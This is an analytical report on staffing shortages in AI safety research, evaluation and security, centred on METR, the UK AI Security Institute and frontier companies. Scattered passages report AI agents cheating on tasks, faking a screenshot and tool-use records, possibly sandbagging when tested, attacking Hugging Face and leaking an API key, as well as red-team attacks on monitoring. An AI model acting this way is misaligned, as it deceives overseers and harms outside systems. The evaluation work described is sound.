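The shortage of people with both skills also matters less if they can learn the second one at work. Anthropic's recruitment page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, says that about half of the company's technical staff had no prior machine-learning experience, that about half have PhDs, and that people hired as engineers do plenty of research. The page is meant to encourage applications, but the figures suggest that Anthropic often hires people who lack one of the two skills.

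### Splitting the work between specialists

An employer that can't find one person with both skills can hire a person for each. Large companies already do this to some extent. Anthropic's advert for *Senior+ Software Engineer, Research Tools* describes a team that builds infrastructure and applications so that researchers can run complex experiments quickly. MATS found that frontier AI companies separate safety research jobs from jobs putting safety measures into products, and fill many of the latter with engineers they already employ. According to Piskala, Microsoft keeps a research division separate from its product teams but still expects its researchers to write prototypes.

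Other jobs combine the two. The duties of Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Research Scientist, Tokens* include making the computing cluster more reliable for big jobs. Piskala argues that the boundary between research and engineering is disappearing across the industry, but the argument relies on job descriptions and companies' accounts of themselves, which are better evidence of what employers hope for than of what their staff do.

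Piskala's best example is training a model on many chips, which regularly have to pool their results. This pooling can slow down training. A systems engineer might make it faster, while a machine-learning researcher might have the chips pool less often and correct mathematically for the resulting errors. Each specialist could produce a good version of their own solution without anyone comparing the two approaches.

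Splitting the work also requires people to agree on things in advance, which busy teams forget to do. Hugging Face admits that it rushed into the later stages of training SmolLM3 before many of its tests were ready. One test was ready only a few days before the model's release. The staff doing this later training thought they should have discussed with the pretraining team which abilities to preserve, and built those tests much earlier.

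As a rough illustration, suppose that diagnosing a strange result takes six handovers between an engineer and a researcher, and each adds half a day because the other person is busy. If the team is renting 384 GPUs at $2 an hour each, the three-day delay costs about $55,000. Ten such delays a year would cost about $550,000, enough to justify paying much more for someone who can do the whole diagnosis alone. On eight GPUs, the same delay costs $1,152, so two specialists who sometimes wait for each other work perfectly well.

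Better tools can reduce the need for handovers. Du and colleagues built a display that links changes in the reward to individual attempts and the reasons they ended. In one run, the score on held-out tasks fell from 0.556 to 0.150. The display showed that only 60 of 172 attempts had reached the grader, so the score fell because task setup had failed, not because the model had got worse. Their staff can also export a snapshot of a run for a researcher without cluster access to examine.

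Some of the diagnosis can also be automated. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes using one set of AI judges to investigate whether tasks that nobody solved were hard or broken. Another set checked whether successful attempts had exploited gaps in the tests, but someone still had to know that these were the right questions to ask.

An organisation's need for people with both skills depends largely on its size. A frontier company can employ separate specialists, build tools for them and have a few people who understand both fields work where the two overlap. A nonprofit with four technical staff loses less money when a run stalls, but it may not have a position for a cluster engineer, so most of the four need some of each skill.

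## Which skills can be learned only inside frontier AI companies?

Most technical safety work can be done outside frontier companies. A student with a laptop can test a finished model for deception, and a university group with a few dozen GPUs can train small models from scratch. But some skills depend on models, code and users that only frontier companies have, so other employers who want those skills mostly have to hire people who have worked at one.

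### What it costs to practise

In cheaper experiments, a researcher pays to query someone else's model or rents a few GPUs to alter an open-weight model, whose trained numbers anyone can download. *Simulating Complex Multi-Turn Tool Calling Interactions in Stateless Execution Environments* (2026) trained several models to use software tools over long conversations. It used eight H100s, a common type of AI chip, and LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added numbers and leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

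Training small models from scratch takes a mid-sized cluster. *LinMix* (2026) trained about 7,000 tiny models to choose the data mix for larger ones, then trained models with 1 billion and 4 billion parameters. People on a project like this learn to plan a big run from small ones and to manage many jobs at once.

Few organisations outside the companies train anything much larger, and fewer explain how. One exception is the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit that worked with several universities on a family of open models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 32-billion-parameter model took 56 days on 1,024 H100s. The table shows costs for all three projects at $2 per GPU-hour, the rate assumed in *Olmo 3*.

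| Access needed | Skills | Example | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop or a few rented GPUs | Designing experiments, testing models, fine-tuning | Fine-tuning on 8 GPUs | $75 to generate 5,000 training conversations; $160 if training takes ten hours |
| Mid-sized cluster | Planning and running many training jobs | A 4-billion-parameter model on 32 GPUs | $3,400 a run; about $100,000 for the whole project |
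| Large cluster | Keeping one long run going | Olmo 3 on up to 1,024 GPUs | $2.75 million |
| A frontier company's own systems | Putting safety measures into products, examining frontier training runs | Changing how Claude or Gemini responds to users | Not for sale |

About a third of the computing time for *LinMix* went on work that did not end up in the reported experiments, such as preliminary work and failed jobs. A trainee's budget has to cover this kind of work too.

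MATS budgets $12,000 of computing per fellow, enough for three of the 4-billion-parameter runs. Kidd said on The Cognitive Revolution that most fellows spend far less and that hardly anyone runs short. This suggests much safety research is cheap, although fellows presumably choose projects that fit the budget. None of them can practise on a run like Olmo 3, which cost about twice the combined budgets of all 120 fellows planned for summer 2026.

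### Putting safety measures into products

MATS found in late 2025 that frontier companies separate safety research from the production work of building safety measures into the models customers use. Production work is difficult because a measure that reduces one kind of harmful output can make the model worse at following instructions, writing code or getting facts right, as Shah explained about Gemini.

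Suppose a commercial model receives 10 million requests a day, of which 1,000 ask for help with something dangerous, and it helps with 200 of those. An engineer retrains it on more examples of refusals, and it now helps with only 20. But the new version also refuses 0.5% of harmless requests, up from 0.1%. That is about 40,000 more harmless requests refused every day, including many questions about chemistry homework, or more than 200 for each dangerous answer prevented. A company might accept this tradeoff to prevent help with biological weapons, but not to prevent rude jokes.

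The engineer then has to find out what else changed. If the old version solved 60% of 500 coding problems and the new one solves 59%, the difference could easily be chance. It would take about 19,000 problems to barely distinguish a real drop of one percentage point from chance, assuming the two versions' results are independent. The engineer also has to check many abilities besides coding. Other teams may have changed the same model that week, so the drop may have nothing to do with the safety measure.

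MATS concluded that nobody can study this work outside the companies. An outsider can measure how often a released model refuses harmless requests, but cannot try a different fix and see how it performs on the company's internal tests and with real users. The companies prefer to fill these jobs with their own engineers because they already know the systems and the production standards. Outsiders have a better chance at the research jobs, especially if they specialize in an area such as evaluating language models.

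The companies sometimes recruit outside their own staff, as public adverts from Anthropic's Safeguards team and Google DeepMind show. But Google DeepMind asks for experience in a frontier AI environment, which favours people from rival companies.

### Hiring people who have been inside

An outside organisation that wants people with this experience can hire them from the companies, usually at close to company pay, or do without. Kidd estimated in January 2026 that a junior software engineer at a frontier company might earn about $350,000, and guessed that many people at mid-level and above earn over $1 million, even on safety teams. Research scientists at the nonprofit FAR AI earned roughly $100,000 to $170,000, though Kidd thought that might have risen. A few nonprofits can compete, such as METR, which raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026.

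Equity makes leaving a frontier AI company more expensive. Jacob Coxon, who had worked on pretraining at both OpenAI and Anthropic, quit Anthropic two months before his shares would have vested (become his to keep), according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Equity also makes it harder for former employees to become evaluators. They know the company best, but many of them own part of it, and Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate.

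In September 2026 two safety researchers announced moves from frontier companies to METR. One of them, Joe Benton, had left Anthropic's safety team two weeks earlier. Benton (2026) wrote in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety, and that a company could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing. Benton doubted that governments would be willing to restrain AI development while outsiders could not see what was happening, and wanted to show that independent checks are possible.

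Josh Engels left Google DeepMind's AGI safety team. The Chinese technology outlet IT之家 reported in *谷歌研究员离职警告* (2026) that Engels had enjoyed the job and turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI, but thought the risks from advanced AI had become too high. At METR, he planned to study why models become misaligned, whether existing safeguards are good enough and whether the industry can solve the problem.

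Benton's essay does not mention pay, and Engels had rejected two companies that could presumably have paid more than any nonprofit. If worry about AI drives such moves, outside employers cannot attract many more people by raising salaries. They may gain several experienced people after an alarming summer and none the following year. Benton and Engels also came from safety teams, and neither account mentions production work, so METR may still lack people who have done it.

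### Getting access without joining

Outside evaluators now have another way to gain inside experience. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team what it calls employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six people can use Anthropic's equipment, office space and internal tools.

OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce in November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the terms. Depending on the assessment, the outside evaluators can see source code, training data and checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training). Apollo is sending six people for four months, and METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the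 employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

The reasons for giving evaluators this access also suggest that some skills are hard to learn outside the companies. Evaluators used to test mainly the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Such tests also cannot show whether a company's monitors cover every copy of the model running on its own computers, or what staff do when a monitor raises an alarm. Evaluators who have never seen these internal systems have had little chance to learn where they fail.

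So far, only a few people have benefited from working as embedded evaluators, and they cannot pass on much of what they learned. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. Embedded evaluators also inspect safety measures rather than build them into products, so they are unlikely to learn much production work.

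### How exclusive is the experience?

The Olmo 3 project suggests that MATS overstated its conclusion about production work. Its developers faced a similar balancing problem. They improved the data for coding, maths and other abilities separately, then tested how each candidate mix affected the whole model. Someone who has done this has practised much of what production safety work requires, though without millions of users.

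Anyone can study the result, because Ettinger and colleagues released the data, code, training logs and intermediate checkpoints. Most of the 56 days went on pretraining, which ran for about nine and a half days on 512 GPUs and another 35 on 1,024, including restarts after crashes. Reading the logs teaches less than being there, however. At full size the cluster cost about $2,000 an hour, and someone had to decide whether an odd result was worth stopping for. During the 56 days the team also mostly applied a recipe it had already worked out, so a newcomer who joined on the first day would have missed most of the research.

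People can get some hands-on practice with smaller open projects. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) describes fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on 32 to 64 GPUs and lists changes since Olmo 3 in how the work was divided among the chips. Goodfire's engineers learned to collect activations from a trillion-parameter model without working at a frontier company. Public laboratories can also help. Foreman's talk on keeping a training run going was for a course at Argonne, a US government laboratory with its own supercomputers. But a course is much easier to offer than computing time, and Olmo 3 used about 1.4 million GPU-hours.

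Open models also let outsiders make discoveries before the companies publish them, or catch mistakes that private data would hide. Ettinger and colleagues cite two 2025 studies of a strange result in reinforcement learning, in which spurious rewards improved a model's test scores as much as correct ones. Their explanation is that the test questions had already appeared earlier in the model's training. Such overlap is hard to rule out because developers of many open-weight models do not publish their training data, so the Olmo team released a training set that it had checked for overlap with the test questions. This finding concerns research methods more than safety, but a safety team that reports success with a new training method needs to make the same check.

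The knowledge that remains exclusive to frontier companies is mostly about one company's users, tools and training recipes. Much of it loses its value when a person changes jobs, since an engineer who knows Anthropic's codebase would still have to learn Google's. A general sense of how training goes wrong and which records to ask for is more useful to an evaluator. Inside knowledge also goes out of date quickly. Some frontier teams told MATS that their processes had "completely changed" in three years.

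### Practising on a shared codebase

Employers suggested to MATS that training programmes could teach some of the missing skills. Trainees would share a computing cluster and a large model codebase, navigate other people's code, and submit changes for review. Nobody appears to have published results from a trial of this approach.

MATS has a cluster, but its fellows tend to rent GPUs individually from services such as RunPod. Kidd explained that many experiments need so much tinkering that a shared system gets in the way. This is sensible for research, but it means many fellows never have to fit their code into a system that others depend on.

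A trial could run without a frontier company's help. The training code for Olmo 3 is public, so a programme could have 20 trainees work on a shared copy for a month, adding features, fixing bugs and reviewing each other's changes. They could test their work by training a 1-billion-parameter model. At the *LinMix* rate of 233 GPU-hours a run, 40 runs would cost less than $19,000. The programme could then compare how many trainees got engineering jobs with how many did in a similar group who had worked alone. The hard part would be finding senior engineers to supervise the reviews, because the employers who want this training are also short of them.

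## Why are evaluators short of people who can build and run evaluations?

METR, the best-known evaluator, says it can raise the money to grow but cannot find the people. It reports this difficulty even though testing a finished model takes far less computing than training one, and much of the daily work is software engineering.

### From a task to a published result

To measure how much of a machine-learning engineer's job a new model can do, an evaluator needs someone to write tasks, such as making a slow training program run faster, and a grader that identifies good answers. METR rates each task's difficulty by how long human testers take to finish it (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026), so it also has to find and pay the testers.

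METR summarises the results as a time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time. If a person needs time *t* for a task and the model's horizon is *h*, the method amounts to fitting a curve of the form

*P*(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ˢ)

where *s* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

Engineers then build an isolated environment for each task, so that an agent can't read the grader's files, break into other computers or find work from an earlier attempt. METR uses Inspect, an open-source evaluation program from the UK government, and Hawk, its own software for running Inspect in the cloud. METR (2026) advertised for an infrastructure engineer to look after both.

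The next job is to run many agents at once. METR's *Engineering Lead*, an early job advert, describes a platform that could run a hundred agents in parallel, compared with many thousands of containers now. The increase matters because five models attempting 200 tasks eight times each make 8,000 attempts. If each takes six hours, running them one at a time would take five and a half years, and running 2,000 at a time would take a day. If 3% crash, someone has to look into all 240, because counting a crash as a failure makes the model look weaker than it is.

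Evaluators also have to draw out the model's best performance, which they call elicitation. An agent is a model plus a harness, the software that gives the model tools and feeds the results back to it. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face said in October 2026 that a better harness could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one, EconoTimes reported. An evaluator who tries only one harness may therefore get a result that reflects the harness rather than the model.

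A model might also deliberately underperform in a test. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, explained on an 80,000 Hours podcast that evaluators had worried less about this when they could read all of a model's reasoning. OpenAI hid the reasoning of its newer models, so evaluators could miss a model working out that it was being tested and playing down its abilities.

The opposite problem is cheating, which inflates a model's success rate. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, a newsletter article about METR's 2026 risk report, reports that 16% of successful runs on the hardest tasks involved cheating. In one incident METR documented, an agent faked a screenshot. If a model succeeds in 100 of 200 attempts but cheats in 16 of those successes, counting the 16 as failures lowers its success rate from 50% to 42%. With *s* = 1 in the formula above, that shortens its time horizon by 28%. METR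 runs automated monitors to catch cheating and deliberate underperformance, but it still wants evaluation staff who can spot problems by reading transcripts closely.

Finally, the team has to report how uncertain the result is, which gets harder as models improve. Suppose a model passes 19 of the 20 longest tasks, each of which takes a person eight hours. Its true success rate on such tasks could be from about 75% to 99%. With *s* = 1, those rates give horizons of 24 and 792 hours, or about three working days and 20 working weeks. Running the same 20 tasks again would not narrow the range much, mainly because the suite has no harder tasks.

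### Each new model needs another round

A researcher writing a paper may need an experiment to work only once, but METR has to repeat its evaluations on each important model and keep the new results comparable with the old. Over a few months ending in early 2026, it added five models to its time-horizon measurements, three of them from different companies, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). Between then and June, it reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report and spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring systems. In June, it published a pre-release evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

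Engineers have to connect each model to METR's harness, check that software changes haven't altered the scores, and finish in time for the results to affect a decision. A script that fails one time in ten is a nuisance in a single experiment, but if ten evaluations each depend on such a script, there is a 65% chance that at least one goes wrong.

Evaluation tasks also become too easy as models improve. Most tasks in METR's original measurements took people eight hours or less, and the length of task that models can complete has doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America. At that pace, if a suite's hardest tasks are eight times as long as the best model can complete, models will catch up in a year. Replacing the suite is expensive. If three testers at $100 an hour each spend 40 hours on a task, measuring its difficulty costs $12,000, and doing so for 50 tasks costs $600,000.

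METR released its replacement in November 2026, with much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) lists eleven contributors, equal to nearly a third of METR's staff that August, although some may have contributed only briefly. In one of the new tasks, models had to design evaluations. METR's staff judged none of the results useful, so for now people still have to design evaluations.

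### What METR says it lacks

In August 2026 Barnes told Business Insider that people were a bigger bottleneck than money in AI safety research. METR then had 35 staff and was offering up to $503,000 a year, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese account of the interview. Barnes wanted a team many times larger and said METR could raise the money for it.

METR's finances support the second part. METR raised $71 million in commitments in six months. That would pay for its 35 staff for more than four years at the per-employee budget of AVERI, the nonprofit that designs standards for AI audits. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) reported that AVERI was trying to raise $13 million to cover 14 staff and two years of operations, which is about $464,000 per employee per year.

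METR probably spends more per person than AVERI, but AI companies donate some of its computing. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI paid for about $400,000 worth of tokens that METR used to investigate the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face. An evaluator that refused such donations would have to spend nearly as much on one investigation as it would on another employee.

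Barnes also said that a rational society would put a larger share of its AI investment into evaluation, governance and risk research. Neev Parikh, a METR researcher, came closer to describing a hiring problem, saying that the shortage of people limited how many questions the team could study, especially about how models reason internally. Parikh wished the whole field were ten times larger.

Barnes and Parikh were both talking about AI safety researchers in general. The $503,000 matches the top of the pay range for METR's evaluation-execution job, which is mainly engineering, but neither of them singled out evaluation engineers as the hardest people to find.

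METR's recruiting is more persuasive evidence of a shortage, because the organization has advertised more widely and made it easier to apply. It recruits through the talent page of 3Blue1Brown, a popular mathematics channel, where a page titled *METR* invites viewers to speed up a small GPU program or to cheat their way to a high score without an AI reviewer noticing. METR's older listing for general applicants mentioned a trial of one to four weeks, but its *Careers* page now says that in-person trials typically last about two days.

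METR also pays travel costs for candidates and offers relocation support. Because it is a nonprofit, it can sponsor H-1B work visas outside the annual lottery, which gives it an advantage over AI companies in hiring from abroad.

### Has METR raised its pay?

METR's advertised salaries have risen since 2024, although the jobs are not the same. In 2024, METR advertised for research engineers to write tasks, study elicitation, run evaluations and improve the tools. The closest match in 2026 is the evaluation-execution post, which METR describes as running models on tasks, building software to improve the evaluations, managing several evaluations at once and explaining the results. METR also advertised for research scientists in 2024, and the closest recent match is *Member of Technical Staff, Research*.

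| Type of work | 2024 | 2026 | Bottom of range | Top of range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research engineering, then evaluation execution | $180,000–420,000 | $286,000–503,000 | +59% | +20% |
| Research science, then research staff | $158,000–365,000 | $250,000–450,000 | +58% | +23% |

In both rows the bottom of the range rose much more than the top. METR may be paying everyone more, with the largest rises for junior staff. Or it may have stopped hiring at the most junior level, which would raise the bottom of the range without increasing anyone's pay. The second explanation would fit what many employers told MATS in late 2025, which was that they wanted people who needed little supervision.

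METR was already offering high pay in 2024, when it advertised for a manager of evaluation production at $209,000 to $555,000. The top of that range is higher than anything in the table. In September 2026 it offered up to $578,583 for a specialist in investigating cyberattacks (Ottenheimer, 2026, *METR DFIR Role*).

METR says its base salaries are competitive with those of the top AI companies, so its salary ranges may simply have followed theirs. But METR has no shares to give, so an engineer who receives $400,000 in salary and $400,000 in shares from an AI company would lose half their income by moving to METR for the same salary.

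METR's president, Chris Painter, told Business Insider that more company employees might accept this once there was a clear system of regulation. If so, METR struggles to hire partly because able people do not yet see evaluation as an established career, which higher salaries would do little to change.

### Government institutes pay less and add checks

The UK AI Security Institute, which develops Inspect, wants many of the same people, but its top salary of £145,000 (about $193,000) is only about two-thirds of the lowest salary for METR's evaluation post. Most recruits will earn less than £145,000. In its June 2026 *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* listing for the model transparency team, which studies whether tests still work when models recognise them, the institute expected to pay £85,000 to £95,000, or up to £115,000 for an exceptional candidate.

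For that money it wanted engineers who could write production-quality Python, had worked with language models at scale and had supported researchers. Scientists needed research taste and had to be able to find holes in safety claims. Both had to be able to supervise AI agents and check the quality of the agents' work.

The institute says these jobs fall outside the government's usual pay framework for digital specialists because they require such deep expertise. Yet the total salaries in its September listing were the same as in June. The institute had raised the base salary at each level and cut the technical allowance by the same amount. Recruits gain a little, since the institute contributes 28.97% of base salary to their pensions. At the second-lowest level, the change adds about £900 a year to pension contributions.

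The September listing, the AI Security Institute's *Misuse Red Team*, was for people who test the safeguards on frontier models by attacking them. The institute was open to applicants from junior to principal level but said an ideal candidate would have a strong record of published research. Applicants may face up to six stages, including a technical assessment, a research interview and a final conversation with senior leaders.

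Successful candidates then need a criminal record check and basic security clearance. The institute strongly prefers people who are eligible for a counter-terrorist check, and some jobs require more than that. Recent arrivals in Britain can find these checks harder to pass because vetting usually depends on several years of residence. But the institute says it may be able to hire people of any nationality, and it encourages those who do not meet the standard civil service requirements to apply anyway.

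The institute's staff can test several companies' unreleased models and read reasoning that the companies hide from the public. Someone who wants to evaluate models might value this access more than a higher salary at an organisation with less access.

The institute also advertises its "direct lines" to the prime minister's office. In the United States, closeness to political leaders has raised concern. The UK institute's nearest American counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), an independent division of the Commerce Department. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. An engineer who wants to publish unwelcome findings might hesitate to join, although nobody has shown that the center has lost recruits because of the arrangement.

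Governments also rely on METR's small staff. METR partners with UK AISI and gives technical assistance to the European AI Office, the European Commission body that oversees the EU's rules for general-purpose AI.

### How audit laws would raise demand

Companies have mostly decided for themselves whether outsiders can test their models, but several American states are starting to change that. Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that requires audits of whether companies keep their own safety promises. Johnson (2026) reported in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that California's governor signed two laws in September, one setting standards for independent verification organisations and the other creating a registry of evaluators. Stan expects California to certify the first of these organisations by 2028.

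The Massachusetts bill would go further than Illinois by adding independent assessments of catastrophic risk roughly every four months. Suppose it covers five companies and each assessment takes eight people two months. Three assessments a year at each company would take 240 person-months, or 20 people working full-time. If each company's yearly audit takes another six people two months, the total rises to 25 people, or about 70% of METR's staff in August. Other states could accept the same audits, or they could increase the total by requiring their own.

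Eight people may also be too few for each assessment. Maurice Chiodo, a University of Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, because it cannot audit a role that none of its members understands. If each assessment needed 20 people instead of eight, the assessments alone would require 50 full-time staff. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, also reports Chiodo's view that auditors mainly need access to people, since a million documents are no more useful than none.

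METR says that its evaluations do not yet run with the scale, reliability and speed that formal regulation would require, and it created the evaluation-execution post partly to fix this. Delays would matter more under regulation, because missing a legal deadline could hold up a product or let an unexamined model go on sale.

Irwin reported in November 2026 that supporters of these audits were themselves warning about staffing, and that training enough auditors might take longer than many people realise. Painter was more hopeful, as was Purser of AVERI. Painter told Business Insider that the field could grow very quickly once the industry or the government settled on clear rules.

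Painter may be right, because a law can increase the number of auditors as well as the demand for them. An accountant can train for years, confident that companies will always need audits, but until recently nobody could be that confident about demand for AI evaluation. A law also gives evaluators paying customers and a reason to hire ahead of time. But demand can jump on the day the law takes effect, while training takes a year or more.

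Lawmakers can soften this by phasing the requirements in. Representative Sara Jacobs told Irwin that she and her colleague Don Beyer were writing a federal bill in which the government would do some of the work while independent organisations built up their capacity. Another federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would make auditors judge whether the largest developers' safety practices are good enough, which takes more expertise than checking whether a company kept its promises. Irwin thought the bill was unlikely to pass in the current Congress. New York lawmakers dropped an audit requirement from their bill before it became law, so a forecast of demand based on pending bills could easily be too high.

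### How much of the shortage do evaluators create themselves?

For evaluation engineering, METR wants strong software engineers who work quickly and pay attention to detail. Research judgment, good writing and project management are nice to have but not required, and METR does not list a degree or a minimum number of years of experience. Thousands of people meet these requirements as written, so either METR's standard for a strong engineer is much higher than the requirements suggest, or most qualified people don't want the job on the terms offered.

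Location requirements probably contribute to the shortage. METR expects technical staff to be in its Berkeley office three to five days a week, and it lists even its cloud infrastructure job as on-site, although the computers are elsewhere. UK AISI is a little more flexible and lets some staff work from government offices in cities such as Edinburgh, Bristol and Salford. Evaluators have good reasons to keep staff together, including protecting unreleased models. But an employer that says its main limit is people could probably find more of them by allowing remote work on parts of the job that involve no secrets.

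METR can also absorb only a limited number of new hires at a time. Even if it grew by 60% a year, which is very fast, it would take three years to reach about 140 people. So part of the staff shortage that Barnes describes as a lack of talent would remain even if enough qualified people were available.

Conflict-of-interest rules can exclude former company employees who own shares. Personal ties can also be a problem, and METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. SE Gyges argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR would probably have to withdraw from judging Anthropic if it followed the rules for accountants, who generally cannot audit people they have lived with or dated.

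SE Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff to be a meaningful check on Anthropic. Fixing this shortage would make conflicts of interest worse, and vice versa. Suppose 200 people could evaluate a frontier model well, but 80 of them own shares in an AI company and another 40 have close personal ties to its staff. Rules excluding both groups would leave 80 candidates. The public might still prefer a smaller pool of evaluators it can trust.

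Embedding evaluators inside companies adds to the shortage. Chiodo worries that evaluators who share an office and Friday drinks with a company's staff will find it hard to criticise them. Moving evaluators between companies every few months could help, but each move takes someone away from a system they have only just learned, so the same amount of evaluation would need more people.

*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives think the existing safety groups are too close to the top AI companies. Other businesses could compete for the work, such as the defence contractor Booz Allen, which already evaluates AI systems for clients. This suggests that counting only the staff of METR and similar nonprofits underestimates how many people could become evaluators. Booz Allen's head of AI, Eric Syphard, warned that many evaluations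 test only performance and omit important measures, such as how often a model introduces security flaws into software. Staff who have run only performance tests would need retraining before they could test whether a model cheats or hides its abilities.

The conflict of interest from owning shares may become easier to resolve. Anthropic recently sold shares to the public, so its former employees should eventually be able to sell theirs before working as evaluators. The conflict from friendships with former colleagues would be harder to resolve.

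## How scarce are security engineers, and who competes for them?

METR has advertised higher salaries for security engineers than for the people who run its evaluations. This is a little surprising, because security is an established profession and almost every large organisation employs security staff. An AI safety employer ought to find it easier to hire a security engineer than someone who already knows how to study deceptive models.

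### Why security counts as safety work

A frontier company's safeguards work only while the company controls the model. The company can filter the model's answers, ban people who misuse it and train it to refuse dangerous requests. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without the filters and retrain it until it stops refusing. The company can't update the stolen copy or switch it off.

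Frontier weights cost hundreds of millions of dollars to produce, but a thief can easily use them, according to IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a think-tank report that draws on 21 security experts. The weights' size makes them harder to steal, because nobody can memorise terabytes of numbers and copying them takes time. For example, if a company limits traffic out of its weight storage to one megabyte a second, a thief needs 23 days to copy two terabytes, which gives the security team time to notice.

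Training methods are harder to protect, because an employee can carry an idea out in their head. RAND, a research institute with long ties to US national security work, has identified 44 ways an attacker might obtain this kind of knowledge. A government that obtained it could train its own model without safeguards.

Evaluators hold secrets too, and an attacker who can't get into Google might try an evaluator with 35 staff. Between March and June 2026, METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In an account of its security, METR (2026) says the most sensitive things it handles include keys to models without their usual safeguards, reasoning that companies hide from users, and details of training methods and release dates.

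### What the jobs involve

Security engineers at a frontier AI company control which people and programs can read a model's weights, and they watch for unusual copying. Much of this work concerns insiders. For example, a researcher may need to run hundreds of experiments on a model, so an engineer has to build a system that allows this without letting the researcher download the model.

UK AISI's security engineers do similar work for researchers who test companies' unreleased models. UK AISI wants them to build "paved roads", which are ready-made tools with safe settings, so that the easiest way for researchers to do something is also secure. Its advert says the right person would rather build one of these tools than write a policy.

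The agents under test are a newer security problem. METR's *Platform Engineer, Application Security* describes running early versions of unreleased models on tasks that last several days, in which the models write and run their own code. The engineer has to isolate that code from everything else. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all reached real-world systems during security tests that summer, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords and keys. METR's initial scan found no sign that agents had hacked outsiders during its own evaluations. UK AISI has published an incident report about an agent's unsanctioned behaviour in a routine cyber test, and in October it described security changes to its evaluations and the work that remained.

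METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Cyberforensics* is an advert for investigators to work out what happened after an incident. They would work inside a frontier company for up to several weeks at a time, probably with one to four colleagues. METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face illustrates how difficult this work can be. Ottenheimer, a hostile critic of METR, picked out several problems from its report. OpenAI's transcripts of the agents' activity lacked timestamps for individual actions, so the investigators had to build an approximate timeline. At least 96 of the transcripts also contained faked records of tool use.

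### Two attacks on METR

In March 2026 a METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server. AI had written much of the app that controlled them. The app was supposed to require a Google login, but a bug silently turned the login off. An attacker found the app, and METR suspects they were looking through newly registered websites for this kind of mistake. The attacker asked an agent on the server for its API key, the password that lets a program use a company's models, and the agent revealed it. Over the next three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits on public models.

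METR said it didn't notice because using huge numbers of tokens and getting strange error messages are both normal in its evaluations. It added that no bill arrived, because the model's developer had given it the credits for free, and that it had no way to put a spending limit on that key.

In early May, METR received a tip that hackers were targeting it. They seemed to want money, and possibly access to frontier models. They used agents to search for weaknesses, tried passwords on METR's login services and sent staff phishing messages. METR turned off nearly all its public services while it investigated.

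Around the same time, METR's public transcript viewer had a bug that could have let outsiders read a database of unpublished evaluation data. METR had also accidentally put some sensitive output from private models in that database. An independent researcher found the bug, and METR paid a bounty. The hackers had probed that part of the viewer in passing, but METR found no sign that they discovered the bug.

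METR believes neither attack exposed sensitive information, and it treated both as near misses. It has since hired a security lead and bought more help from Calif, its security consultancy, and it plans to hire a full-time security engineer. It also separated its public services from its internal systems, added spending alerts where it could, and began reviewing apps that researchers want to make public.

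Ordinary security practice would have prevented most of this. Nobody needs to understand AI safety to set a spending alert or to forbid staff from putting the organisation's keys on personal servers. But spotting the theft from the usage figures alone would have required knowing how much an evaluation normally uses.

### How far the frontier companies have got

The usual yardstick is *Securing AI Model Weights*, which Nevo, Karpur and colleagues published for RAND in 2024. It defines five security levels by the kind of attacker a company could stop. A company at level 1 can stop amateurs, one at level 3 can stop crime syndicates and dishonest insiders, and one at level 5 can stop one of the world's most capable governments, even when the company is a top-priority target. The report covers 38 distinct routes of attack, according to a summary of the same name by Irregular, a co-author's company.

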